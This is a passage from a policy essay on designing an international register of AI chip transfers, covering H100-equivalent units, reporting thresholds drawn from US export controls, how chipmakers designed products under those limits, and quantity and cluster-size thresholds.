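### A unit that outlives its reference

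The H100 is also getting old. By January 2026 it accounted for less than 10 percent of Nvidia's AI revenue, according to The Decoder. A register that opened in 2028 would use a reference chip that hardly anyone was still buying.

Energy statisticians have long added up oil, coal, gas and electricity in tonnes of oil equivalent, a unit the International Energy Agency fixes at 41.868 gigajoules. Real crude oils contain somewhat more or less energy than that, and the world's mix of fuels has changed a great deal, but the unit has stayed the same. Readers can therefore compare a country's energy use in 1990 and 2020 without knowing which oil fields were producing in either year. An H100-equivalent can work the same way once it is defined as a fixed number of operations, even if Nvidia stops making the chip.

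A government that preferred a Huawei chip as its reference could publish its own totals in Ascend-equivalents, provided it used the same measure of performance. Similarly, China reports its energy use in tonnes of standard coal, each 29.3 gigajoules, which anyone can convert to tonnes of oil equivalent by multiplying by 0.7.

Energy statistics also depend on a choice that the totals don't show. For nuclear power, the International Energy Agency counts the heat that the reactor produces and assumes that a third of it becomes electricity. For wind, it counts only the electricity. A terawatt-hour of nuclear electricity therefore appears as about 260,000 tonnes of oil equivalent and a terawatt-hour of wind electricity as 86,000, though the electricity is the same to the consumer. Statisticians accept this because the agency publishes the convention and applies it consistently.

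Energy statisticians agree to convert fuels by their heat content in joules, but chips have no single property of that kind because calculation speed and memory are separate and buyers need both. Using a fixed reference chip keeps totals comparable over time but doesn't determine which measure to use.

Instead of keeping a fixed reference, the register could replace the H100 every few years with whichever chip is then most common. That would keep the unit familiar, but every replacement would change the old totals. If the register switched to the B300, a country with 100,000 H100-equivalents would have about 39,500 B300-equivalents by the 8-bit rate, or 26,400 by TPP, even though its chips were the same. With a fixed reference, the numbers keep growing. If the world's stock tripled every year, 15 million H100-equivalents would pass a billion in four years, but readers can get used to billions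 more easily than to a unit that keeps changing size.

### Rules for a register

A register that publishes H100-equivalents should also publish its conversion table. The staff could add the conversion values to the list of models, with the date and source of each specification. The label on every total would include the measure used, as in "42,600 H100-equivalents (TPP)".

The values for past years should not change. Suppose a country imported 10,000 B300s in 2026 and the register published 37,900 H100-equivalents by TPP. If the staff later decided that the 8-bit rate was the better measure and replaced the old figure with 25,300, a reader comparing two editions might think that a third of the chips had left the country. The staff should keep the original series, start a new one beside it, and publish both for at least one year so that readers can compare them. They could also calculate the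 new series for earlier years, as long as the old figures remained available.

Mistakes need different treatment from changes of method. If a designer misstated a chip's speed, the staff should correct the total, date the correction and leave the earlier figure visible. Epoch AI did much the same with an error in a count. In early January 2026 it estimated that Amazon had deployed about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. Amazon disclosed a figure of 1.4 million the next month, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* adopted it while recording that the first estimate had been too high by a factor of about 1.8. At roughly two thirds of an H100 per chip, the correction lowered the total by more than 700,000 H100-equivalents, a larger error than most disputes about conversion would produce.

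Readers can identify the source of such a change only if the register keeps device counts beside the converted totals. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* data does this, with the number of units in one column and H100-equivalents in another. Having both figures also helps explain why estimates differ. Epoch AI compares its smuggling estimate with one by an analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, and finds that its own total is 47 percent higher in H100-equivalents but only 23 percent higher in chips. About half of the disagreement is therefore about which models were smuggled, and better evidence on the models could narrow it even without better evidence on the number of chips.

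The counts also have to be specific enough that the totals can be recalculated later. Epoch AI puts H100s and H200s in one group because Nvidia never said how many of each it sold. The grouping doesn't affect a total based on the 8-bit rate, but nobody could calculate total memory from it.

Chips that governments report as "unlisted" will have no conversion value at first. The staff should show how many there are as "not converted" and add them to that year's total once they have a value. If the table treated a missing value as zero, 50,000 units of a new chip would be left out of a country's total in the year when other governments most wanted to know about them.

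## Deciding which chips must be reported

The register's list of models will contain hundreds of processors, and governments will want to report only some of them. A chip threshold determines which ones. The United States has published such a threshold since October 2022, in entry 3A090 of its export-control list. Nvidia has designed chips to fit under each version, which shows that manufacturers can design around a published threshold.

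### The American cut-offs

Entry 3A090 uses TPP and performance density, which is TPP per square millimeter of logic die. A data-center chip falls under the entry if it meets the criteria in any row of this table.

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any |
| a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| b.1 | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
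| b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023) lists the same cut-offs for October 2023, and they were still in the Bureau of Industry and Security's text of February 2025. The November 2026 rule changed which buyers and destinations need a license. National Law Review's account of that rule mentions no change to the cut-offs, so they appear to still apply.

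Like the arms register's warship rule, the entry has an either-or form, so it can cover small chips that are dense enough. Nvidia's L4, a small data-center card, has a TPP of only about 1,940, but its die measures 294 square millimeters. Its density is therefore about 6.6, which puts it under a.2.

The lower band (b.1 and b.2) makes it expensive to avoid coverage by keeping a chip's TPP just under 4,800. A data-center chip with a TPP of 4,799 falls outside the band only if its density is below 1.6, which takes about 3,000 square millimeters of logic silicon, or nearly four H100 dies. A chip with a TPP just under 2,400 needs only about 750 square millimeters to do the same, which fits on a single die.

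### Chips designed to fit under a limit

The first version of the entry, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), covered a chip only if it reached 4,800 on a measure much like TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The A100 met both conditions. Nvidia kept the chip's computing speed, reduced its data exchange rate to 400 gigabytes a second and sold it in China as the A800. It then made the H800 from the H100 in the same way.

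If a rule covers only chips that meet two conditions, a designer can avoid it by failing either one. Nvidia chose to slow the links between chips in its H800, which hurt its customers less than failing the other condition would have. The Chinese company DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, so the slower links did not prevent the training of a strong model.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the link condition and added a performance density threshold. Nvidia responded with another set of chips for China, each with published specifications just below one of the new thresholds.

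| Chip | TPP | Logic die (square mm) | Density | Why it falls outside 3A090 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | TPP under 2,400 and density under 3.2 |
| L20 | 1,912 | 609 | 3.1 | Density under 3.2 |
| L2 | 1,544 | 294 | 5.3 | TPP under 1,600 |
| RTX 4090 D | 4,707 | 609 | 7.7 | A gaming card with a TPP under 4,800 |

BIS had expected that some chips would stay under the density threshold but still defeat the purpose of the rule. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes a "gray zone" for these chips, in which exporters might have to notify BIS before selling them and BIS might later require licenses.

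In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth. Officials had turned to memory because the H20's memory outperforms the H100's. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for H20 stock and orders it could no longer use, before the government let sales resume that summer. The company's next design for China, the RTX 6000D, had a memory bandwidth of 1,398 gigabytes a second, just under the new limit of 1,400.

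BIS imposed that limit by letter to the companies concerned. An international register could not do the same, because every government has to be able to read the threshold it reports against.

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security set a limit to fit existing chips. It agreed to consider sales to China case by case if a chip had a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and gave Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X has the same peak speed as AMD's MI300X, so its TPP is 20,920, which is 80 below the TPP limit.

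That rule also makes it harder to design a chip to fit its limits. It covers only chips already on sale in the United States when BIS published it, and applicants have to explain any change to a model's specifications since its launch. A register can't restrict itself to existing chips in this way because it has to keep recording new ones.

Chipmakers probably have less reason to design around a reporting threshold than around a licensing threshold. A refused license can cost a company billions of dollars, while a report takes a few minutes and gives up some secrecy. A chipmaker is unlikely to waste silicon to avoid reporting, though a government that wanted to hide its purchases might ask for a chip just below the threshold.

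### What happened to the supercomputer limits

The United States had already tried to keep its export limits current as computers got faster by revising them repeatedly. In the 1990s it measured computers by composite theoretical performance (CTP), in millions of theoretical operations a second (MTOPS). From early 1996, a company could sell a computer of up to 7,000 MTOPS to a civilian buyer in countries such as China and Russia without a license. The Clinton administration raised that limit several times, to 85,000 by January 2001, and the Bush administration raised it a year later to 190,000, or 27 times the 1996 limit.

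The increases often came late. Under a 1997 law, the president had to report to Congress 180 days before raising the limit for these countries, and lawmakers did not shorten the wait to 60 days until 2000. In the meantime, ordinary computers reached the export limits, including Apple's Power Mac G4 desktop in 1999.

Changing the CTP limit eventually stopped being enough, because buyers could link ordinary computers into a cluster that outperformed a restricted machine, and CTP was a poor guide to newer processors. In December 2005 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed on a new formula and new control levels, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). They replaced CTP with adjusted peak performance and set the new limit at 0.75. One H100 scores about 31 on this measure, about 40 times the limit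 that once marked a supercomputer.

Governments have also kept revising the new limit. A decade later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary* rule had a separate part for changes to it.

If a register had used these limits to record supercomputer exports, a 10,000-MTOPS machine sold to a Chinese university would have counted in 1996 but not in 2002. Recorded exports could have fallen while the computing power sold each year was rising. After 2006, nobody could have converted the old totals into the new measure without knowing which computers they included, because the two formulas weight processors differently.

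The repeated increases reflected policy as well as technological progress. In a 2022 speech, excerpted in Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls* (2022), Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, described the old approach as a "sliding scale" that kept the United States a couple of generations ahead. He wanted the largest possible lead instead. That helps to explain why BIS has kept the 4,800 cut-off as chips have become faster. The cut-off was about 30 percent of the leading Nvidia chip's TPP in 2022 and 8 percent in 2025.

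### Keeping a threshold current

A register has a different purpose from an export control, but it must also either keep its threshold fixed as chips improve or change it. A fixed floor is the simplest option. A floor of 4,800 TPP would mark the same performance in 2028 and 2035, so anyone could compare returns across years. But more and more ordinary chips would cross it. A country's total could jump because its gamers had bought new cards, and that would look like a build-up to anyone who saw only the total. The $10,000 threshold for reporting cash payments on the US tax form has a milder version of this problem. Congress set it in 1984, and it now covers much smaller purchases in real terms because prices have roughly tripled, whereas chip performance can triple in two or three years.

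Scheduled expert review avoids that drift because a group meets every year or two and raises the floor when too many harmless chips have crossed it. Experts can also notice features that a formula would miss, such as the H20's fast memory. But governments can be slow to act on expert advice, as they have been with the UN arms register, and a single state can block a change if the group needs consensus. Each revision also breaks the data series, though on a known date.

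Governments could avoid some of those arguments by agreeing on the steps in advance. In 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security did this for the transistor counts that help a chip factory show that a product is not a controlled AI chip. The limit for a package without high-bandwidth memory rises from 30 billion transistors to 35 billion for exports in 2027, and to 40 billion from 2029. Read literally, the text sets no higher figure for 2028, a kind of gap that drafters should check for. Preset steps make planning easier, but they rest on a guess about how fast chips will improve.

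An automatic index would tie the floor to actual progress, for example by setting it at a tenth of the TPP of the fastest chip on sale. The floor would have been about 1,580 in 2022, when the H100 came out, 4,000 in 2024 with the GPU in the GB200, and 6,000 in 2025 with the GPU in the GB300. A state that imported 10,000 A100s (TPP 4,992) in each of those years would have reported them in 2022 and 2024 but not in 2025. The last rise in the floor would have come entirely from the GB300's faster 4-bit arithmetic. An index spares governments a yearly negotiation, but it also lets quirks of the measure change which chips must be reported.

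A fourth method would tie the limit to what a rival can make. In August 2025 John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, proposed a "rolling technical threshold" in a letter to the commerce secretary. Under his plan, China could buy chips no more than slightly better than the best its own companies made in volume, and the limit would rise as those companies improved.

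A floor set above China's best chip could work for export licenses, where one government decides alone, but it would suit a register badly. The floor would depend on estimates of Chinese production, and published speeds for Huawei's Ascend 910B alone imply a TPP between 4,480 and 6,400. It would also exempt most Chinese chips and cover most American ones, so the United States would be unlikely to accept it. Figures from different years would stop being comparable whenever Huawei released a better chip or analysts revised their estimates of an old one.

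Whichever method governments choose, they can keep the register's totals comparable across years by only ever raising the floor. Suppose the register opened in 2028 with a floor of 4,800 and raised it to 10,000 in 2031. Because returns list the models, the staff could remove the chips between 4,800 and 10,000 from the earlier totals and publish a continuous series from 2028 at the higher floor. If governments instead lowered the floor to 1,600, nobody could restate the earlier years, because those returns would omit the chips between 1,600 and 4,800.

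That is a strong reason to start low. The best approach is probably a fixed floor that a technical body reviews every two years and may raise but not lower. After each increase, the staff would publish the old series beside the new one, as they would after a change in the H100-equivalent.

### Gaming cards

Gaming cards do much the same arithmetic as AI accelerators, and the fastest have exceeded the American performance threshold. Nvidia's RTX 4090, released in 2022, has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 5,280. Its 2025 successor, the RTX 5090, reaches about 6,700.

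A note to the US entry excludes gaming cards and other chips that are not "designed or marketed for use in datacenters" unless their TPP is 4,800 or more. The RTX 4090 is therefore covered, but the RTX 4090 D, which Nvidia made for China from the same die, isn't. Its density of 7.7 would put it under a.2 if Nvidia sold it for data centers. For gaming cards that reach 4,800, the Bureau of Industry and Security allows license exceptions, one of which requires the exporter to notify the bureau in advance.

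The note depends on how the maker describes the product, but buyers can put the product to another use. In late 2023, Chinese workshops were taking RTX 4090s apart and rebuilding them as cards that fit into servers.

A drafter could instead use a physical test based on how fast a chip's links are. Data-center chips for training have fast links to each other, and the H100's total interconnect bandwidth is 1,028 gigabytes a second. An RTX 4090 has only the standard connection to the rest of the computer, which runs at 64 gigabytes a second. Shavit used this difference to separate training chips from gaming chips. But Nvidia's L40S, a data-center card with a TPP of about 5,860, also has only the standard connection. A test based on links alone would exempt it along with the gaming cards, although companies buy it to run trained models.

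The tests work better together, so the register could exempt a model only if its maker doesn't sell it for data centers and it has no fast links to other chips. The staff would decide this once for each model and mark it on the public list, so customs officers would not have to judge what a shipment of cards was for. If the staff later found that data centers were buying an exempt card in bulk, they could end its exemption. Earlier shipments would still be missing from the register, but that gap is acceptable because the exemption spares governments from reporting home gaming computers.

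### Three possible floors

The next table applies floors of 1,600, 4,800 and 15,000 TPP to actual chips, without any density condition or exemption for gaming cards. The US entry starts at 1,600 TPP and has its main cut-off at 4,800, while 15,000 is slightly below the H100's TPP. Figures marked "about" are based on rounded or estimated speeds.

| Chip | TPP | Floor of 1,600 | Floor of 4,800 | Floor of 15,000 |
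|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPU in the GB300 | 60,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google TPUv7 | 36,912 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AMD MI300X | 20,920 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia H100, server version | 15,832 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia H100, plug-in card | about 12,100 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 12,000 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amazon Trainium2 | about 10,500 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 (gaming) | about 5,280 | Yes | Yes | No |
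| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 4,480 to 6,400 | Yes | Depends on version | No |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 D (gaming) | 4,707 | Yes | No | No |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | Yes | No | No |
| Nvidia RTX 4070 (gaming) | about 1,870 | Yes | No | No |
| Nvidia L2 | 1,544 | No | No | No |

The 15,000 floor would keep returns short and leave out every gaming card now on sale, but it would also exempt the Ascend 910C and Trainium2. A state could install a million 910Cs, equal to about 760,000 H100s by TPP, without reporting any of them. Only the plug-in version of the H100 would be exempt, which would encourage importers to choose it.

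The 1,600 floor covers nearly every chip that a rival government might care about. It also covers the RTX 4070, a mid-range card for home computers, so it would work only with an exemption for gaming cards. Even with that exemption, it would cover some data-center chips near the bottom of the range that matter little unless someone buys them in large numbers.

The 4,800 floor seems a poor compromise because China's H20s, which IFP estimates at about 1.46 million, would not appear in any return. Ascend 910Bs would be reportable or exempt depending on the version, and Nvidia could take the RTX 4090 below 4,800 by switching off about a tenth of its processing cores, as it did for the Chinese variant.

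A memory bandwidth threshold would cover the H20, which a density threshold misses because Nvidia gave the chip a low density on purpose. A chip could be reportable if it had either a TPP of at least 4,800, or both a TPP of at least 1,600 and a memory bandwidth of at least 2,000 gigabytes a second. The H20, at 4,000 gigabytes a second, would qualify. The RTX 4090 D, at about 1,000, and the RTX 4070, which has even less bandwidth, would not. Like the warship rule, this gives two ways to qualify, with memory bandwidth in place of missile range. The measure also suits a register because BIS has already defined total memory bandwidth and chipmakers usually publish it.

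The memory bandwidth threshold would need the same regular review as the TPP threshold. The RTX 5090 already reaches about 1,800 gigabytes a second, and faster gaming cards will follow.

### Why a reporting floor can be lower than a licensing floor

This floor would be well below the level at which the United States now restricts many sales, which is reasonable because reporting is much less burdensome for a company than licensing. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimates that submitting a license application takes about 30 minutes, while an entry in the electronic export-filing system takes about three. Those estimates exclude the larger burdens of licensing, which are the wait for a decision and the chance of refusal. A company that files a report can ship without approval.

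Export controls already include lighter tiers of this kind. In 2022 the United States created a lower category for chips that can do 8 trillion operations a second, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). Ordinary phone processors were already faster than that, but the category did not carry 3A090's general license requirement for China. The Biden administration's 2025 plan would have let buyers order up to about 1,700 H100s with only a notification to the government, Khaleej Times reported, but the plan never came into force.

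The closest precedent is a reporting condition in the November 2026 rule. The rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but according to National Law Review, buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the seller reports every month. The reports must give the product name, the TPP, the quantity, the date and the companies involved. An exporter that files these reports already has most of the information a register needs.

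Copying the licensing line would also cause a practical problem, because a register that covered only chips under 3A090 would miss those that makers designed to fall outside it. Restricted countries can buy those chips most easily. Such a register would have missed China's legal imports of H20s when readers most wanted to see them.

Importers may suspect that reporting is the first step toward restriction. They have some reason to, since BIS said that notification in the gray zone could lead to license requirements, and the H20 did later need a license. States can reduce that fear by writing into the register's rules that a listing has no effect on export licensing. But a government could still use published returns to decide what to restrict, and a state that considers this too great a risk may stay out or withhold its quantities. A lower reporting threshold would increase that risk for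 buyers of modest chips, so drafters may have to accept less coverage to get more states to participate.

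## Setting minimum quantities for shipments, yearly totals and clusters

Once governments have decided which chips are reportable, they need a quantity threshold, below which nobody has to report. The threshold can apply to a single shipment, to everything a recipient imports in a year, or to the computing power at one site. US officials have written limits of each kind since 2023, ranging from about 200 to about 100,000 H100s.

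### Shipments and yearly totals

A minimum per shipment is the easiest to apply, since a customs officer can tell from one declaration whether the consignment is large enough. It is also the easiest to avoid, because an importer can split a large order into consignments just below the minimum. The extra freight and paperwork cost little compared with the chips. Some buyers would fall below the minimum unintentionally, because a data center may take delivery in stages as each hall is ready.

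A yearly total removes the incentive to split shipments. The government adds up all the consignments, so 10,000 H100s count as 10,000 whether they arrive in one delivery or twenty.

The United States set both kinds of minimum in the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025 to control how many AI chips reached each country. The rule required a license to send advanced chips to any country, with an exception for small orders. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), the exception let sellers send one final recipient up to 26.9 million TPP in a calendar year, in any number of shipments. That is about 1,700 H100s. According to a legal alert on JD Supra, sellers using the exception also had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more, which is about 202 H100s.

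A buyer of eight-GPU H100 servers could have stayed below the notice level by ordering 25 at a time, since 200 H100s total 3.17 million TPP. Eight such orders would have brought in 1,600 H100s without advance notice. A ninth would have raised the buyer's total to 28.5 million TPP, above the yearly limit.

Yearly limits also have a weakness, because each seller knows only its own sales. If three dealers each sold 1,000 H100s to the same company, the company would be well over the limit and no dealer would know. BIS addressed this by requiring recipients to report when they reached the limit. This is less of a problem for an international register, because a customs office sees what arrives from every seller. But the office has to record every small shipment to know when the total passes the minimum, so a yearly minimum reduces publishing more than record-keeping.

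A buyer can also split an order between recipients. Under a minimum per company, ten subsidiaries could each import 1,699 H100s unreported, and adding subsidiaries would raise the total without limit. The register should therefore apply its minimum to the importing state as a whole. If five states export AI chips and each reports its sales to State B once they pass 26.9 million TPP in a year, State B can receive at most about 8,500 H100s a year unreported, however many companies buy them.

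A yearly minimum could still miss purchases split between years. A state could import 1,699 H100s from a supplier in December and another 1,699 in January, or buy just under the minimum every year for a decade. The register could count over any 12 consecutive months, but a rolling count would be hard to match with annual returns. Carrying unreported amounts forward would be simpler. If a state imported 1,000 H100s in 2028 and 1,000 in 2029, its return for 2029 would then list all 2,000 and give the year each was imported.

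Drafters should also specify that once a total passes the minimum, the return lists all the chips, not only the excess. If some governments reported only the excess, an import of 2,000 H100s would appear as 2,000 in one return and 301 in another.

### The Diffusion Rule's other limits

The Diffusion Rule also set limits far above its allowance for small orders. The table converts them at 15,832 TPP for each H100.

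| Limit | TPP | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before one shipment under the small-order exception | 3.2 million | 202 |
| Small orders to one recipient in a year | 26.9 million | 1,699 |
| Advance certificate for some orders to allied countries | 253 million | about 16,000 |
| National cap for many other countries, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | about 49,900 |

The 253 million figure comes from Hogan Lovells, a law firm. The buyer's certificate had to reach BIS before the "initial" export if the "cumulative" TPP intended for the shipment exceeded that level. The wording suggests BIS meant to treat an order delivered in parts as one order. Counting by order stops a buyer from avoiding the threshold by splitting deliveries, but not by placing several orders.

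BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) argued that training the most advanced models takes large clusters, which should be in places with a low risk of diversion. It also aimed to let trustworthy foreign buyers use AI in fields such as medicine and climate research. Those aims explain why BIS limited quantities and spared small orders, but they don't determine a specific threshold. The White House said at the time that most chip orders fell below the level of 1,700 H100s, especially those from universities, medical institutions and research organizations. The figure therefore seems to reflect what ordinary customers buy more than any estimate of what someone could do with that many chips.

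The White House also said that small orders would not count toward the national caps. Thirty companies that each used the full allowance would have received about 51,000 H100s in one year, slightly more than the national cap for three years. This exemption might be tolerable in a licensing system whose officials are watching for suspicious buyers, but it would leave much of the total out of a register meant to show how much computing power a country is acquiring.

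Nobody learned whether buyers would have used that gap. Companies were due to comply with the Diffusion Rule from 15 May 2025, but BIS announced that month that it would rescind it. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, formally rescinded the rule and confirms that the government never enforced it. The figures therefore show what one administration was willing to let through, but not how the market would have responded.

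### A limit on access to computing power

The November 2026 rule sets its main limit on what a data center provides to its customers. An exporter needs a license to send advanced chips to a foreign data center if the exporter knows that the data center gives or will give certain companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". These are companies based in, or with an ultimate parent based in, China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips in the group, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). BIS wants to stop companies that cannot buy the chips from renting them.

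BIS did not translate the limit into hardware, so the lawyers behind National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) did it themselves.

| Hardware | TPP each | Number needed to pass 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| GB200 NVL72 rack | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| GB300 NVL72 rack | 3,888,000 | 4 |

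The last row depends on which speed counts for the GPU. National Law Review uses 54,000 TPP, which puts three GB300 racks at 11.7 million, just under the limit. IFP's figures imply 60,000 TPP for the same GPU, which puts three racks at 13 million, over the limit. The same problem arises with a single rack of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin. By Nvidia's figures, it performs about 3.6 million trillion 4-bit operations a second when running models (14.4 million TPP), but only about 2.5 million trillion when training them (10 million TPP). For an international limit, the register's list of models would need to specify in advance which figure counts.

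BIS says the rule prevents the use of chips at a level of computing power "that can be used for training or running of advanced SI models" (SI, or super intelligence, is the US government's current term for AI). But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls that level notably low, at less than half the Diffusion Rule's small-order allowance, and ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* (2026) equates it to a very small cluster. A low limit need not be burdensome if few companies cross it, and BIS expects only about a hundred more license applications a year, according to ChinaTalk.

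The limit does not account for time, because TPP is a rate. A Chinese company that rented 10,000 H100s for a week would be far above it, while one that rented 700 for ten years would stay below it, though the second would get about 36 times as much computing. Counting chip-hours would correct this, but only the operator knows the hours, and only afterward. A rate is easier to state and check on a form that governments fill in once a year.

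Alongside the new limit, BIS announced how it interprets an older control on chips exported "for" a company in an embargoed country. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS counts exports to any data center where such a company is the main remote user, with more than half of the total computing power. The two tests cover different sites. A Chinese company that uses 600 of a data center's 1,000 H100s has more than half of the computing power but less than 12 million TPP, while one that uses 5,000 of 20,000 has more than 12 million TPP but only a quarter of the computing power. The percentage test identifies a site's main user, so a drafter concerned with the size of a site can ignore it.

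### How the linking test works

An operator can get around a per-site limit by spreading a customer's chips over several buildings, just as splitting shipments gets around a per-shipment limit. BIS therefore counts access at one data center or across "linked data centers". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes these as facilities whose physical or digital network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data so that they work, in the rule's words, "as a unified whole".

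Suppose an operator has data centers in Malaysia, Thailand and Japan, and rents 300 H100s in each to the same Chinese company. Each site provides 4.7 million TPP. If the three run as separate businesses with separate systems, none passes the limit. But if the operator's software moves the customer's work to whichever site has spare capacity, and keeps the customer's data at all three, the sites count together. Their total of 14.2 million TPP passes the limit, and anyone who knows of the arrangement needs a license to supply more chips to the sites.

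Lawyers disagree over whether facilities must meet all of the test's conditions or only one. Most summaries join the conditions with "and", so facilities must share resources, balance workloads and replicate data. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) uses "or". Many companies copy data from one site to another as a backup, so with "or", a backup alone might link two sites that never work on the same task.

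It is also unclear whose access counts together. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 500 H100s at one site, each has access to 7.9 million TPP and the two together have 15.8 million. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer find no clear answer in the rule. Katten advise operators to track computing power for each customer group across linked sites, which would count unrelated companies separately. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists the threshold and the aggregation method among the issues for companies to raise before BIS's comment period closes on 19 January 2027. The firm also suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the chips that serve Chinese customers from the rest. If they do, the linking test will affect how data centers connect their machines as well as which ones need a license.

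The useful part of the test for a register is that it depends on whether sites work together, regardless of location. A drafter should state explicitly whether backups count, and should add up whole sites so that nobody has to separate the customers at each one.

### The 2023 executive order and the draft treaty

An earlier American test for clusters was more technical. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to report the existence, location and total computing power of any cluster whose machines stood in a single data center, were connected at more than 100 gigabits a second, and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second for training AI. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

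The order referred to "integer or floating-point operations" and specified no number format, so its threshold had several meanings.

| How the operations are counted | H100s needed for 10²⁰ a second |
|---|---|
| 16-bit, without sparsity | about 101,000 |
| 8-bit, without sparsity | about 50,500 |
| 8-bit, with sparsity | about 25,300 |

The spread is wider for newer chips. The GPU in the GB300 performs about 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations a second or 15,000 trillion 4-bit ones, so the threshold would be 40,000 GPUs at 16-bit and about 6,700 at 4-bit. The rule BIS proposed in September 2024 to carry out the order excluded sparsity, but BIS never made it final. A limit in TPP would have avoided most of the confusion, and the drafters would have had to choose between 1.6 billion TPP (the 16-bit reading) and 0.8 billion (the 8-bit one).

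The order set 10²⁰ without explanation, as an interim level until the Commerce Department defined a better one. The figure is probably linked to the order's other threshold, which required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A cluster running at 10²⁰ operations a second would reach 10²⁶ in a million seconds, or about 12 days. The level makes sense if the aim is to know about the few clusters that can train a leading model quickly.

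The single-building condition was already out of date when Biden signed the order. Google trained Gemini Ultra, announced that December, on chips in several data centers. Two linked sites with 60,000 H100s each would have fallen outside the order under the 16-bit count, because neither alone would have reached 10²⁰ operations per second.

The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 sets its limit thousands of times lower, at 16 H100-equivalents, or about 253,000 TPP. Larger clusters would have to be in monitored facilities. The draft also includes a memory test, which matters for chips such as the H20 that have a low TPP but fast memory.

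The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and its drafters worry about unmonitored clusters, so they have reason to set a low limit. Price also helps to explain the limit. They put the cost of 16 H100s at about $500,000, and few private individuals own that much AI hardware, so most people could keep their computers without inspection.

### From cluster size to training time

These limits are easier to compare as training times. The time depends on the number of operations the model needs, the number of chips, their peak rate, and the share of that peak that they reach in practice:

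training time = operations needed ÷ (number of chips × peak rate × share of peak used)

No cluster runs at its peak, because chips wait for data and for each other, and some break down. A reasonable assumption is 35 percent of peak. Meta reported that it trained Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024, with 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations over 30.84 million H100-hours. At the H100's peak of 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, those hours could have yielded 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, so Meta got about 35 percent of peak.

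At that share, 750 H100s perform 750 × 989 trillion × 0.35, or about 2.6 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. They need about 390 million seconds, or 12 years, to reach 10²⁶ operations. A cluster of 100,000 H100s performs 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and reaches 10²⁶ in 33 days. The next table gives the result for each limit, assuming the owner puts all the chips the limit allows into one cluster.

| Limit | H100s | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
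|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | 16 | about 570 years |
| November 2026 rule | 758 | about 12 years |
| Diffusion Rule, one recipient's yearly small orders | 1,699 | about 5 years |
| Diffusion Rule, national cap | 49,900 | about 67 days |
| 2023 executive order, 16-bit count | 101,000 | about 33 days |

Training a model with 10²⁶ operations would take 12 years at the November 2026 limit, but developers have produced strong models with much less computation. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million H800-hours for the final training run of its V3 model. The H800 has the same peak speed as the H100, so 758 H100s could have repeated that run in about five months. BIS's reason for the level holds for a model like V3, which was among the best openly available when DeepSeek released it at the end of 2024, but not for the largest models.

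The calculation also assumes 16-bit training. If a developer trains in 8-bit numbers and keeps the same share of peak performance, each time in the table halves. Better methods shorten the times further by reducing the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability. A company that only wants to run an existing model needs no training time. Anyone who sets a limit from a table like this should treat the times as upper estimates and expect them to fall.

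The arithmetic is most useful for ruling out thresholds. A register that listed only clusters above 100,000 H100s would miss a cluster of 50,000, which could finish a 10²⁶ run in two months. One that listed every cluster above 16 H100s would include many university departments. To find which sites could finish a 10²⁶ run within a year, a drafter can solve the formula for the number of chips, which gives about 9,200 H100s, or 145 million TPP.

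### Should a register of transfers record clusters?

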